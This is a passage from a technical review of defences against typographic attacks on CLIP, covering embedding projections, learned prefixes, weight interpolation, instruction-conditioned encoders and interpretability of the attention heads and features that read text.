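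The "forget to spell" projection raised object accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs the researchers took of objects with misleading handwritten notes. With so few photographs, each figure is uncertain by six or seven points, but the gain is much larger than that. This shows that directions learned from printed overlays also matter for handwriting.

Azuma and Matsui later tested the projection that the team had released, as a baseline for their own defence:

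| Test | Original CLIP | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the *Disentangling* set | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| RTA-100 photographs | 47.2% | 57.6% |
| Ten datasets with printed misleading words, average | 34.6% | 37.4% |
| The same ten datasets without added words, average | 61.6% | 49.5% |

The projection gains 34 points on the team's own photographs but only between 5 and 10 on the other two sets. It never trained on any of these photographs, so the difference probably comes from the small *Disentangling* set itself, which has eight words and a few very different objects. A model can lose a lot of visual detail and still tell those objects apart. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern for another defence. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector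 as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection. They then found the directions that encode added text and suppressed them in CLIP's last layer. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on the *Disentangling* photographs, but only from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 66% to 72% on RTA-100.

The average loss of 12 points on ordinary pictures is about twice what the original ablation showed. On ImageNet, which supplied the training photographs, the loss was 7.6 points. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are particular makes and models, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. Training on ImageNet doesn't encourage the projection to keep directions that distinguish car models if ImageNet's classes don't need them. Cars also have badges and lettering, so some of the loss may come from the model no longer reading them. The projection also lowered accuracy on cars with a misleading word added, the images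 it was meant to help with, from 21.0% to 15.8%.

### Turning a direction down instead of deleting it

A projection either keeps a direction or drops it. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) trained a square matrix that can also weaken a direction by degrees. The training adapted a method that teaches language models to prefer one answer to another. Here the preferred answer was the object in a picture, and the other was the misleading word printed on it. An extra term in the training objective kept the model's answers on ordinary pictures close to the original ones.

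Any such matrix can be written as $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate and $\Sigma$ holds one scaling factor $\sigma_i$ for each direction $v_i$. After training, the user can raise these factors to a power $t$. The similarity between a picture $x$ and a text $y$, leaving lengths and temperature aside, becomes

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^{2t}\,(v_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot y).$$

At $t=0$ every factor is 1 and the model is the original CLIP. A direction with $\sigma=0.8$ has 64% of its original weight at $t=1$, 17% at $t=4$, and about six times its original weight at $t=-4$. Afzali and colleagues varied $t$ from −4 to 4 without further training and found that positive values made the model name the object more often, while negative values made it read the word.

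They infer that reading is linearly separable in CLIP's embedding. The curves show that one matrix can control the balance between reading and seeing, which is useful in itself. But in this test's images, an object and a word compete for the same answer, so one has to lose when the other gains. This trade-off would appear even if the directions for reading and seeing overlapped considerably.

Another linear method removes one known text at a time. Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, used pairs of pictures and texts to fit the matrix $\Gamma$ that best predicts a picture's embedding from its text. They then subtracted the prediction,

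$$x_{\text{corrected}}=x-\Gamma y,$$

where $y$ is the embedding of a description such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image". They printed random class names on pictures from ten ImageNet classes and sorted the results into groups. Before the correction the groups followed the printed words, and afterwards they followed the objects. This evidence consists of example groups and not accuracy figures. The method also needs to know what the writing says, so someone would have to run text recognition first. In return, it leaves CLIP able to read everything else.

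### Removing directions further along

All these methods change the finished embedding or the last layer. *Disentangling* therefore showed that spelling is separable but did not find the units responsible, as *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* points out. Two studies from 2026 looked for directions used for reading in the language model of large vision-language models, the chat-style models that pass an image encoder's output to a language model. Their results don't describe CLIP's own embedding, but they test whether these directions also serve other purposes.

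Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, ran each model on photographs with and without the text in them and measured the differences between the internal vectors. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation in these differences. They then projected out the top five directions in three neighbouring layers. Reading accuracy dropped by 56 points. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 95.7% on counting objects and from 75% to 76% on general questions, but fell from 81.5% to 79.5% on spatial reasoning. The small gains deserve little weight because two tables in the paper give different counting results for several of the same interventions.

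A single direction can hardly encode which of thousands of words a picture contains. It more likely encodes whether the picture contains text at all, so removing it may prevent CLIP from reading the text without erasing the information about spelling.

In InternVL3.5-4B, removing a single direction from an early layer cut reading by 68 points but also lowered spatial reasoning from 69.2% to 25.0%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that reading and general vision are tightly coupled in this model. But in their appendix, they report that removing five directions from four later layers cut reading by 73 points and left spatial reasoning at 65.5% and counting almost unchanged. If those figures are right, reading can be separated from general vision in this model too, but only in later layers.

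*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer et al., 2026) reports more overlap between reading and seeing. The team, which includes Bau from the 2022 projection work, identified the attention heads, about a tenth of the total, that four chat-style models need to transcribe a word in a picture. When they redirected these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to a bird's wing, the model produced the word "feathers". They then combined the heads' weights into one matrix and used its inverse to find directions for particular concepts. Swapping the direction for "ant" with the one for "iPod" made Qwen3-VL-2B describe a photographed ant as an iPod on a plant stem.

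The directions these heads read therefore carry the names of objects as well as written words. Deleting all of them would probably make the model much worse at naming what an image shows. But Steinberg and Gal removed at most a handful of directions per layer, from models whose vectors have thousands of dimensions.

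## Changing the prompt, the weights or the instruction

A projection discards part of every embedding, including parts that help to recognise objects. Three other methods train something else: Defense-Prefix changes how the text encoder represents class names, PAINT changes the image encoder's weights, and Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings uses a typed question to direct the image encoder towards the object or the writing. None of the three needs CLIP's original training data.

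### A learned token before the class name

The text encoder receives each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector. Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui) inserts one extra token directly before the class name, between "a" and "dog" in "a photo of a dog". This token has no spelling, and training changes only its vector. The idea comes from image generation, where a learned token before "dog" can make a generator draw one particular dog.

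The training pictures come from 100 ImageNet classes. Each picture $I$, with correct class $y$, has a copy $\bar I$ with the name of a wrong class printed on it. Let $p$ be CLIP's probabilities over the classes with ordinary labels and $p'$ its probabilities with the prefix in place. Training reduces

$$L=-\log p'(y\mid\bar I)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid I)\,\|\,p'(\cdot\mid I)\big),\qquad \lambda=3.$$

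The first term, the defense loss, is low when the model names the object despite the printed word. The second, the identity loss, preserves the meaning of the class names. It is zero if the prefix leaves the probabilities for the clean picture unchanged, and grows as the prefix changes them more.

Azuma and Matsui tested the prefix with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on ten ordinary datasets, on copies of them with misleading words printed on the pictures, and on the three older sets of photographs:

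| Test | Original CLIP | Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary datasets, average | 61.6% | 60.9% |
| The same datasets with printed words, average | 34.6% | 44.2% |
| *Disentangling* photographs | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| RTA-100 photographs | 47.2% | 58.0% |

The paper reports an average gain of 17.7 points across the three sets of real photographs. RTA-100 contains most of the photographs, so counting every photograph equally gives a gain of about 13 points. By that count, the prefix and the "forget to spell" projection both score about 60%, but the projection loses 12 points on ordinary pictures, while the prefix loses less than one.

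Although accuracy fell only slightly on average, it fell from 44.6% to 40.6% on a set of textures and from 66.3% to 63.8% on flowers. It rose slightly on ImageNet, the source of the training pictures. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ordinary pictures would have dropped to 55.4%.

Training with only the identity loss, which involves no misleading text, still raised accuracy on the real photographs from 46.8% to 51.2%. Some of the prefix's benefit may therefore come from adding any extra token, or from chance in the two small sets. Testing a few random tokens would help show which.

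*Dyslexify* later trained a prefix for an OpenCLIP ViT-L, which raised accuracy by 32 points on the *Disentangling* photographs, 10 on PAINT and 8 on RTA-100. Accuracy on clean pictures rose by 1.9 points on the 100 training classes but fell by 3.4 on types of aircraft. *Dyslexify* suggests that the prefix may also pick up features particularly useful for those 100 classes. RTA-100 is the largest of the three sets and probably the best guide to what a prefix can do, and the gains there were 11 and 8 points.

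### Why changing the labels can help

Defense-Prefix works even though the picture's embedding still contains the misleading word, because CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the labels, and changing the labels can change the result. Gwern Branwen had already shown this in the dispute over the apple and the iPod by rewording the class descriptions. Defense-Prefix uses training instead of a search for better words.

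In fact, a projection does nothing for classification that new labels couldn't do. Suppose the rows of $W$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For a picture $x$, the length of $Wx$ is the same whichever label it is compared with, so the ranking of the labels $t$ depends only on

$$\frac{(Wx)\cdot(Wt)}{\lVert Wt\rVert}=x\cdot t',\qquad t'=\frac{W^{\top}Wt}{\lVert Wt\rVert}.$$

The new label $t'$ also has length 1. Replacing every $t$ with its $t'$ and leaving the pictures unchanged gives exactly the same answers as projecting both the labels and the pictures.

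In the earlier example with two dimensions, one for the object and one for spelling, the mug with a "teapot" sticker was at $(1,\,-1)$, and the "mug" label at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ scored −0.2 and lost. If a prefix moves the "mug" label to $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and the "teapot" label to $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$, "mug" scores 0.2 and wins. The labels still have a spelling component, but it no longer outweighs the object component.

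Like the projection, the prefix can help only where the object's label scores higher than the written word's once spelling counts for less. The probes in *Dyslexify* suggest this is often possible, because information about the object kept building up in the class token through the layers even when the image contained a misleading word.

No one has tested whether the prefix makes the labels encode less about spelling. One could check whether adding it lowers a class name's similarity to an image of the written word more than its similarity to photographs of what the word names.

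The effect of the token's position fits the idea that the token changes how the encoder processes the class name. Accuracy on the real photographs was 64.5% with the token directly before the name, 63.1% with it at the start of the sentence, and 55.7% with it at the end. In CLIP's text encoder, each token draws only on the ones before it, so a token at the end cannot affect the class name. Using two tokens lowered accuracy on the photographs to 60.4%, and using three lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 47.3%.

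### The same prefix in an object detector

Azuma and Matsui also used their method in RegionCLIP, which finds objects by comparing regions of a picture with typed class names. They trained a prefix with OpenAI's RN50x4, the CLIP model that matches their version of RegionCLIP. The prefix needed no further training for RegionCLIP, because it goes into the text encoder. A projection or a set of weights made for CLIP's original image encoder would not fit directly, because RegionCLIP's creators had fine-tuned that encoder.

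They printed a misleading word inside the box around each object in COCO and in LVIS, which has many more classes. The scores below are average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding objects and naming them correctly:

| Test | Clean | Clean, with prefix | Misleading words | Misleading words, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, correct boxes supplied | 65.5 | 65.6 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
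| COCO, model proposes the boxes | 29.6 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| LVIS, correct boxes supplied | 50.2 | 49.9 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| LVIS, model proposes the boxes | 11.1 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The prefix barely reduces performance on clean pictures. On COCO, it recovers about 40% of the performance lost to text in the images when the model is given the correct bounding boxes, but only 18% when the model has to propose them, which is closer to how people would use a detector.

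### Averaging old and new weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* introduced PAINT, short for Patching with Interpolation, as a general way to repair a weakness in CLIP. The first step is to fine-tune the image encoder on pictures that show the weakness, while the text encoder stays fixed. The second is to average the old and new weights,

$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

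where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the image encoder and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. To choose $\alpha$, the team measured accuracy on held-out pictures from the new task and from a task the model should keep doing well, usually ImageNet. They took the value with the best average of the two.

Averaging helps because fine-tuning often damages other abilities, and most of that damage comes late on the path from the old weights to the new ones. One of the team's other experiments shows this clearly. They fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on digits from house numbers and also tested it on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes:

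| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | House-number digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 58.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 75.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 98.0% | 54.6% |

Halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights, the model keeps nearly all of the gain and loses about 3 points on CIFAR-100 instead of 24. Earlier research had found that averaging two neural networks often works when one starts from the other's weights, even though their layers are not linear. Stopping the fine-tuning early or lowering the learning rate gives similar trade-offs, but each setting needs a new training run, while $\alpha$ can be changed afterwards.

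To protect CLIP against misleading text, the team printed wrong class names on pictures from SUN397, a collection of scenes in 397 classes, varying the font, size, colour and position. After patching, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the PAINT photographs rose by 41 points, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one. None of the classes in those photographs appear in SUN397, so the encoder must have learned something about added words in general. Larger models were easier to mislead but also easier to patch.

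PAINT was much less successful when Azuma and Matsui ran it. Average accuracy on the three sets of photographs rose only from 46.8% to 55.0%, and on the PAINT paper's photographs it rose by 8 points instead of 41. They used the smaller ViT-B/32, fine-tuned it on ImageNet pictures, set $\alpha$ to 0.35 and gave the model more than two labels to choose from. The model's size probably explains much of the gap, given the original team's finding about larger models, but no experiment has tested these differences separately.

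In this comparison, PAINT averaged 49.9% on printed words and Defense-Prefix 44.2%, but Defense-Prefix did better on the photographs. Azuma and Matsui conclude that Defense-Prefix, their method, handles changes in the appearance of text better. That is plausible, because fine-tuning an image encoder on printed overlays can train it to discount the look of print, which changing the labels cannot do. But most of PAINT's deficit on the photographs comes from the small *Disentangling* set. On RTA-100, PAINT is only 4.4 points behind (53.6% against 58.0%).

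### Asking the image encoder a question

Defense-Prefix and PAINT both treat the written word as a distraction, but sometimes the user wants the model to read it. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) built an image encoder whose embedding of an image depends on the question. Their method, LIVE, starts from a SigLIP or SigLIP 2 model. The text encoder embeds the question, a new linear layer converts that embedding, and the result enters the vision transformer alongside the image patches. Attention can then combine the question with the patches while the encoder is processing the image.

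For training data, the team had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, which produced about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ given its question, and $a_j$ the text embedding of answer $j$. The loss is SigLIP's,

$$L=-\operatorname*{average}_{i,j}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_{ij}(s\,z_i\cdot a_j+b)}},$$

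where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer belongs to the picture and question and −1 otherwise, and $s$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The text encoder stays fixed, and training changes the image encoder and the new layer. Mao and colleagues describe no training on misleading words, so any resistance to them has to come from learning to follow questions.

They tested this on ImageNet pictures with the name of a different class written on them. The right answer was the written word in one test and the object in the other, where they gave LIVE the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?"

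| Right answer | SigLIP 2 | LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| The written word | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| The object | 48.3% | 51.5% |

The same encoder can therefore favour the word or the object, but the gain in ignoring text is only 3 points. The paper suggests this may be because text encoders often handle negation badly, and an instruction to ignore text also mentions text. An instruction that doesn't mention text might do better. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, LIVE scored 49.3% without an instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object", but the team does not report how well that instruction works on images with misleading words.

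The two clean scores also show that the training lowered ImageNet accuracy, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the more complex questions the model had learned from. Even LIVE's best clean score is 17 points above its score with misleading text, although the instructions differed and the sticker may have hidden part of the object. The paper gives no clean score for SigLIP 2, so the table doesn't show how much the misleading text lowered each model's accuracy.

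The reading baseline is also weak because SigLIP 2 received no instruction, so its 10.5% measures how often the word determined its answer, not how well it can read. In Teker and colleagues' colour test, SigLIP 2 picked the right word every time when the labels were worded like "The text says red". Choosing among ten colours is far easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, but a fair baseline would at least word the labels that way, to show how much of LIVE's advantage requires changing the image encoder.

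LIVE's large lead on the questions about text in MMVP, a benchmark of pairs of similar-looking pictures, is hard to trust. LIVE scored 66.7% and the same-sized SigLIP model 26.7%. All the older models' scores in the benchmark's nine categories are multiples of one fifteenth, but some of LIVE's, such as 76.7%, are not. It seems that the older models had to get both pictures in a pair right, while LIVE received credit for each picture separately. If so, guessing would give the older models 25% and LIVE 50%.

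### What each method needs and what happens to reading

| | Defense-Prefix | PAINT | LIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Labelled, with wrong words added | Labelled, with wrong words added | Pictures with machine-written questions and answers |
| What training changes | One token vector | The image encoder | The image encoder and a new layer |
| Stored picture embeddings | Still valid | Need computing again once | Need computing for each question |
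| Reading afterwards | Intact in the picture's embedding | Not measured | Available on request |

Liu and colleagues rate Defense-Prefix as resource-intensive, but they are comparing it with methods that need no training. Azuma and Matsui trained their prefix on a single graphics processor, and since the image encoder never changes, its outputs would only need to be computed once. The method does require passing gradients through the text encoder and giving it a vector that matches no typed word, which a service that accepts only ordinary text would not allow.

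PAINT needs full access to the image encoder's weights but only 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The PAINT paper estimates that training a ViT-L/14 from scratch takes about 10,000 times as much computation. LIVE needs much more computation than PAINT, with 122,000 steps on 256 of Google's TPU cores, plus the computation used to generate the questions.

With Defense-Prefix, reading is easy to recover. A photo library could keep one embedding per picture, use the prefix when someone searches for dogs, and leave it out when someone searches for a sign with the word "dog" on it. But the prefix protects only comparisons with typed labels. If a chat-style model passes the image encoder's output straight to a language model, the language model would receive the same misleading signal as before.

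PAINT changes that output, so it could help such a model, but it may also make the model worse at reading. Every word added to the images during fine-tuning is wrong, so the encoder may learn to discount text in general. The team reports no reading test for the model patched this way. A user who needs both abilities could keep the original weights alongside the patched ones, or choose a smaller $\alpha$.

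It might also be possible to patch one model both to read text and to ignore it. PAINT improved reading in the house-number experiment, and fine-tuning on house numbers also raised accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST from 76.4% to 93.2%. Patching one model on nine tasks together worked almost as well as making nine separate models, but these tasks did not require conflicting answers to the same picture. For a mug with a "teapot" sticker, the correct answer would be "mug" in one task and "teapot" in the other. Without an instruction or differently worded labels, nothing would indicate which answer was wanted.

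## Where reading happens inside the image encoder

A projection or a learned prefix can weaken a written word's influence without showing which parts of the encoder produce that influence. Some researchers have looked for those parts by describing what each attention head or neuron adds to the embedding. Others have changed a head's behaviour and checked whether CLIP's answer changed, which gives stronger evidence of whether the head matters.

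### Labelling attention heads with text

Gandelsman and colleagues used their breakdown of the embedding to measure how much each part of an OpenCLIP model directly contributes to it. Replacing the contributions of all the MLP blocks with their averages lowered zero-shot accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Doing the same for every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. In ViT-L, those four layers have 64 heads in total.

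To describe each head, the team wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with the head's outputs for many pictures and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, most of them general, that ChatGPT wrote:

1. For each description, it computes the dot product of the text embedding with the head's output for every picture.
2. It picks the description whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
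3. It removes that direction from the head's outputs and from the other descriptions, then repeats the process.

The aim is a set of descriptions $T$ that captures as much as possible of the variation in the head's outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$,

$$V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_T(c_k-\bar c)\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average output and $\mathrm{Proj}_T$ keeps only the directions of the chosen descriptions. With 60 descriptions per head and everything else averaged out, the model still reached 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

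Many heads had a topic, such as colours, shapes or places. For head 8 in layer 22, the top five descriptions were of photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so this is the second-last layer.) For head 11 in layer 23, the top descriptions were of the letters N and J, followed by "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". Three other heads had a single letter among their top five.

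These labels are only a rough guide. When the team noticed letters in the first results, they asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of letters, which gave letters more chances to be picked. They also did not design the pool of descriptions to cover particular written words, so a head that distinguishes "sofa" from "lamp" might get a letter as its closest label.

Gandelsman and colleagues switched off the heads labelled with places and tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, which can mislead a classifier. In ViT-L, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five random sets of heads switched off instead. A text label can therefore identify heads that affect the answer, at least for places. They did not report switching off the letters head.

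Bu and Gandelsman argue that the ResNet-based CLIP models have too few heads for each to have one topic, so they split each head's contribution further, by neuron.

### Tracing neurons through later heads

Neurons are harder to study than heads. In a vision transformer, they sit in the MLP blocks, which add almost the same thing to the class token for every picture. But a neuron also writes to the image patches, and later attention heads can carry its output from there to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, call this the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, it is

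$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i\,a_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}w_n\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the class token's attention weight on that position in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The vector $w_n$ is the neuron's output vector, $W^{l',h}$ is the matrix the head applies to it, and $P$ is the projection into the shared space. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch and a later head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 times a fixed vector to the embedding through that head. If the class token doesn't attend to the patch in any later head, the neuron's activation there adds nothing this way.

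Switching neurons off and measuring the overall change can miss much of this, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the loss. When the team replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with their averages, the model still scored 52.3% on ImageNet. When they averaged out only the second-order effects, so later layers could not compensate, it scored 29.6%.

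The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, which are just before or among the layers whose heads contribute most directly. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of pictures and pushed the embedding in roughly one direction. That direction often mixed unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron pushed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

The paper's main examples are neurons for things like snow and limousines, so it offers a way to trace reading neurons, such as those Goh and colleagues described, but not a list of them. It also leaves out one route that could matter for reading, in which a neuron marks a patch as containing letters and so causes later heads to attend to it. The second-order effect includes what a head carries from a patch, but not a neuron's influence on where the head attends.

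### When the word reaches the class token

*Dyslexify* trained two probes at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the added word. The word probes can recover the added word from the finished class token, and they can also show at which layer the word arrives there.

The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network to a final accuracy of over 99%. This pattern held for every model size.

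Both probes generally became more accurate after an attention block and less accurate after an MLP block. The team also counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the class token. In layers 3 to 7 of ViT-B, this number tended to rise after attention and fall after the MLP. They suggest that MLP blocks compress or discard information, but a linear probe would also become less accurate if an MLP block kept the information but encoded it nonlinearly.

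Training data may affect how clearly the class token encodes writing. The word probe did better on a CLIP model for X-rays than on one for skin lesions, possibly because X-rays often carry printed markers such as an "R".

The probes use only the class token, so their low accuracy in early layers means that the word has not reached that token in a form a linear probe can use. The encoder may already have recognised the letters in the patches at that stage.

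### Heads that attend to writing

To find the heads that bring the word in, the *Dyslexify* team measured how much of each head's attention falls on text. Let $A_t(x)$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ in picture $x$. The typographic attention score of a head is

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}.$$

Both inner sums exclude the weight the class token gives to itself, so if a head puts 0.4 on the class token, 0.3 on patches with text and 0.3 on other patches, the fraction for that picture is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Dividing the total by the number of pictures gives the average fraction and leaves the ranking of the heads unchanged.

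The team used 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre, in the two lowest rows of patches. In an encoder with 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would put an average of about 14% of it on those two rows. In ViT-B, a few heads had average shares more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after the layers with these heads.

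Because the text was always in the same place, a head that favours the bottom of a picture would also score high. Such a preference is unlikely to fully explain the score of head 5 in layer 6, which was the highest in ViT-B. The team compared this head's attention on ImageNet pictures with and without a word at a random position. With the word, the head put more weight on the patches and less on the class token. The pictures without an added word fell into two groups, and many in the group with more patch attention contained watermarks or copyright tags.

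This head's attention to image patches is enough on its own to distinguish the two sets of pictures fairly well. When one picture was drawn at random from each set, the one with an added word had more patch attention 88.7% of the time. The rest of the head's attention goes to the class token, which seems to serve as an "attention sink", where attention goes when a head has little to pass on.

The next experiment tested whether this matters for CLIP's answers. The team selected a group of heads with high scores and fixed the class token's weight on itself at a chosen value $\alpha$. They rescaled the patch weights so that all the weights still added up to 1:

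$$A^{\alpha}=\left[\alpha,\;(1-\alpha)\frac{A^*}{\lVert A^*\rVert}\right],$$

where $A^*$ is the list of patch weights and $\lVert A^*\rVert$ is their sum. If a head puts 0.6 on the class token, 0.3 on a patch with text and 0.1 on another patch, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 changes the patch weights to 0.6 and 0.2. At $\alpha=1$ the head carries nothing from the patches.

The higher $\alpha$ was set, the less likely the added word was to determine the answer. The paper's figure caption gives the opposite direction, which contradicts the equation and the main text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* later varied $\alpha$ in five models and found the direction given in the main text, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

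The experiment shows that these heads carry information that can make CLIP choose the written word. *Dyslexify* had selected them partly because switching them off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, so an effect at $\alpha=1$ is unsurprising. The results at intermediate values also show that the word's influence depends on how much the heads draw from the patches.

### What a head takes from the patches

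Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what that information is. A head could attend to a label on a mug because of the letters or because the label is a white rectangle. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the attention weights with the vectors the head extracts.

Let $v_j$ be the vector a head extracts from position $j$ and $A_j$ the class token's weight on that position. The head's output is $o=\sum_j A_jv_j$. For a direction $u$, which might stand for some concept, the strength of the output is $F=o\cdot u$. If $s_j$ is the attention score behind the weight $A_j$, then

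$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(v_j\cdot u-F).$$

This is positive if more attention to position $j$ would strengthen the output along $u$. Suppose a head gives half its weight to a patch with letters and half to a patch with a mug's handle. If the letters have a strength of 2 along $u$ and the handle has 0.4, then $F=1.2$, and the formula gives 0.4 for the letters and −0.4 for the handle. If both patches had a strength of 1.2, it would give zero for each, even though the letters would still get half the head's weight.

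The text attribution score keeps only the positive values. It compares their average over patches with text, $M_{\text{text}}$, with their average over the other patches:

$$\text{text attribution}=\frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}}+M_{\text{other}}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that text and other patches contribute equally, and a score near 1 means that nearly all the positive contribution comes from text. The team added the text along the edges of 1,280 ImageNet pictures so that they would know where it was.

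Liu and colleagues draw candidates for the formula's direction $u$ at random, using 16 for each dimension of the head's vectors, or 1,024 for vectors of 64 numbers. They compare this to a lottery in which a few directions happen to line up with a concept. If 1% of directions were good enough, about 300 draws would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A good direction is easier to find within a single head than in the encoder's full vectors, because fewer unrelated concepts interfere.

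However, a head's final score is an average over all the directions, including those that line up with nothing. For random directions, the average positive value at position $j$ works out to

$$\frac{A_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the head's vectors. No concept is left in this expression. It is the attention weight multiplied by how far the patch's vector is from the head's output. The score averages ratios of such values, so the match is not exact. Still, the random version seems closer to a refined attention score than to evidence of what a head encodes. This may also be why different random draws lead to similar results.

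Liu and colleagues select heads that score at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer, which gives 15 heads in ViT-H/14. They choose only from the last fifth of the layers, so their method cannot pick head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B. In their plots of the last half of the layers in two models, high-scoring heads were spread fairly evenly in ViT-B/16 but had a gap from layer 22 to layer 26 in ViT-H/14.

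### Sparse features for writing

Directions from a sparse dictionary are more likely to be meaningful. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer* had already used a sparse autoencoder to find directions for added text, but it did not identify the heads responsible. In *From What to How* (2025), Dreyer and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the output of whole layers. A feature learned from a whole layer may draw on many heads, which makes it hard to trace to particular ones.

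*Label-Free Localization*, by the same team that used the random directions, gives each head its own set of features. A small encoder turns the head's output into feature activations, 16 for each number in the output. A shared decoder uses the 128 strongest activations to predict what the attention layer adds to the residual stream. Each feature's direction can replace the random $u$ in the text attribution score.

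When the team trained a single dictionary of the same size on all the heads together, the most important head accounted for only 10 to 14% of a feature, not far above the 6 to 8% expected by chance. However, the single dictionary reproduced the layer's output more accurately than separating the heads did.

The dictionary also allows a second score, called clarity, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced to judge how coherent a feature is. For a feature $c$, take the $N$ pictures that activate it most and average the similarity between their embeddings $e_i$, scaled to length 1:

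$$\text{clarity}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}e_i\cdot e_j.$$

A feature for mallards has high clarity because its pictures all show similar ducks. A feature for writing may respond to a product label, a book cover and a watermark, which look quite different, so its clarity is low. In ViT-B/16, one text feature in head 7 of layer 10 had a text attribution of 0.92 and a clarity of 0.23. An object feature in head 4 of the same layer had a text attribution of 0.07 and a clarity of 0.70.

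Many of these features respond to particular words. The team added words from a 100-word list to 2,500 pictures and looked at the ten pictures that activated each text feature most. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of the text features had the same word on at least half of their ten pictures. A single average direction for text in each head located the writing poorly, while individual features did much better. This suggests that the heads represent which word is present as well as whether there is one.

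### How well the scores agree

Text attribution and clarity use different information, so agreement between them is some evidence that both track the same property. In all 29 layers in the last fifth of each of the five models, heads with higher text attribution tended to have lower clarity. The correlation was close to zero in the early layers that the team scored. Each layer has too few heads for its correlation to be reliable, and layers of the same model are not independent.

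A more useful check is whether the scores predict what a head does. The team switched off one late head at a time and measured how much object accuracy improved on pictures with misleading text. They then calculated the rank correlation between this improvement and each score, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Method of scoring heads | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, separate dictionaries | 0.712 | 0.404 |
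| Clarity, one dictionary for all heads | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Text attribution, separate dictionaries | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text attribution, one dictionary for all heads | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Attribution without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |

Separate dictionaries greatly improve clarity but barely affect text attribution, which works slightly better without a dictionary. Switching off heads picked with random directions also protects CLIP about as well as switching off heads picked with the dictionaries. The dictionaries are therefore more useful for examining what a head encodes than for finding heads by text attribution. In ViT-H/14, even the best score leaves much of the ranking unexplained.

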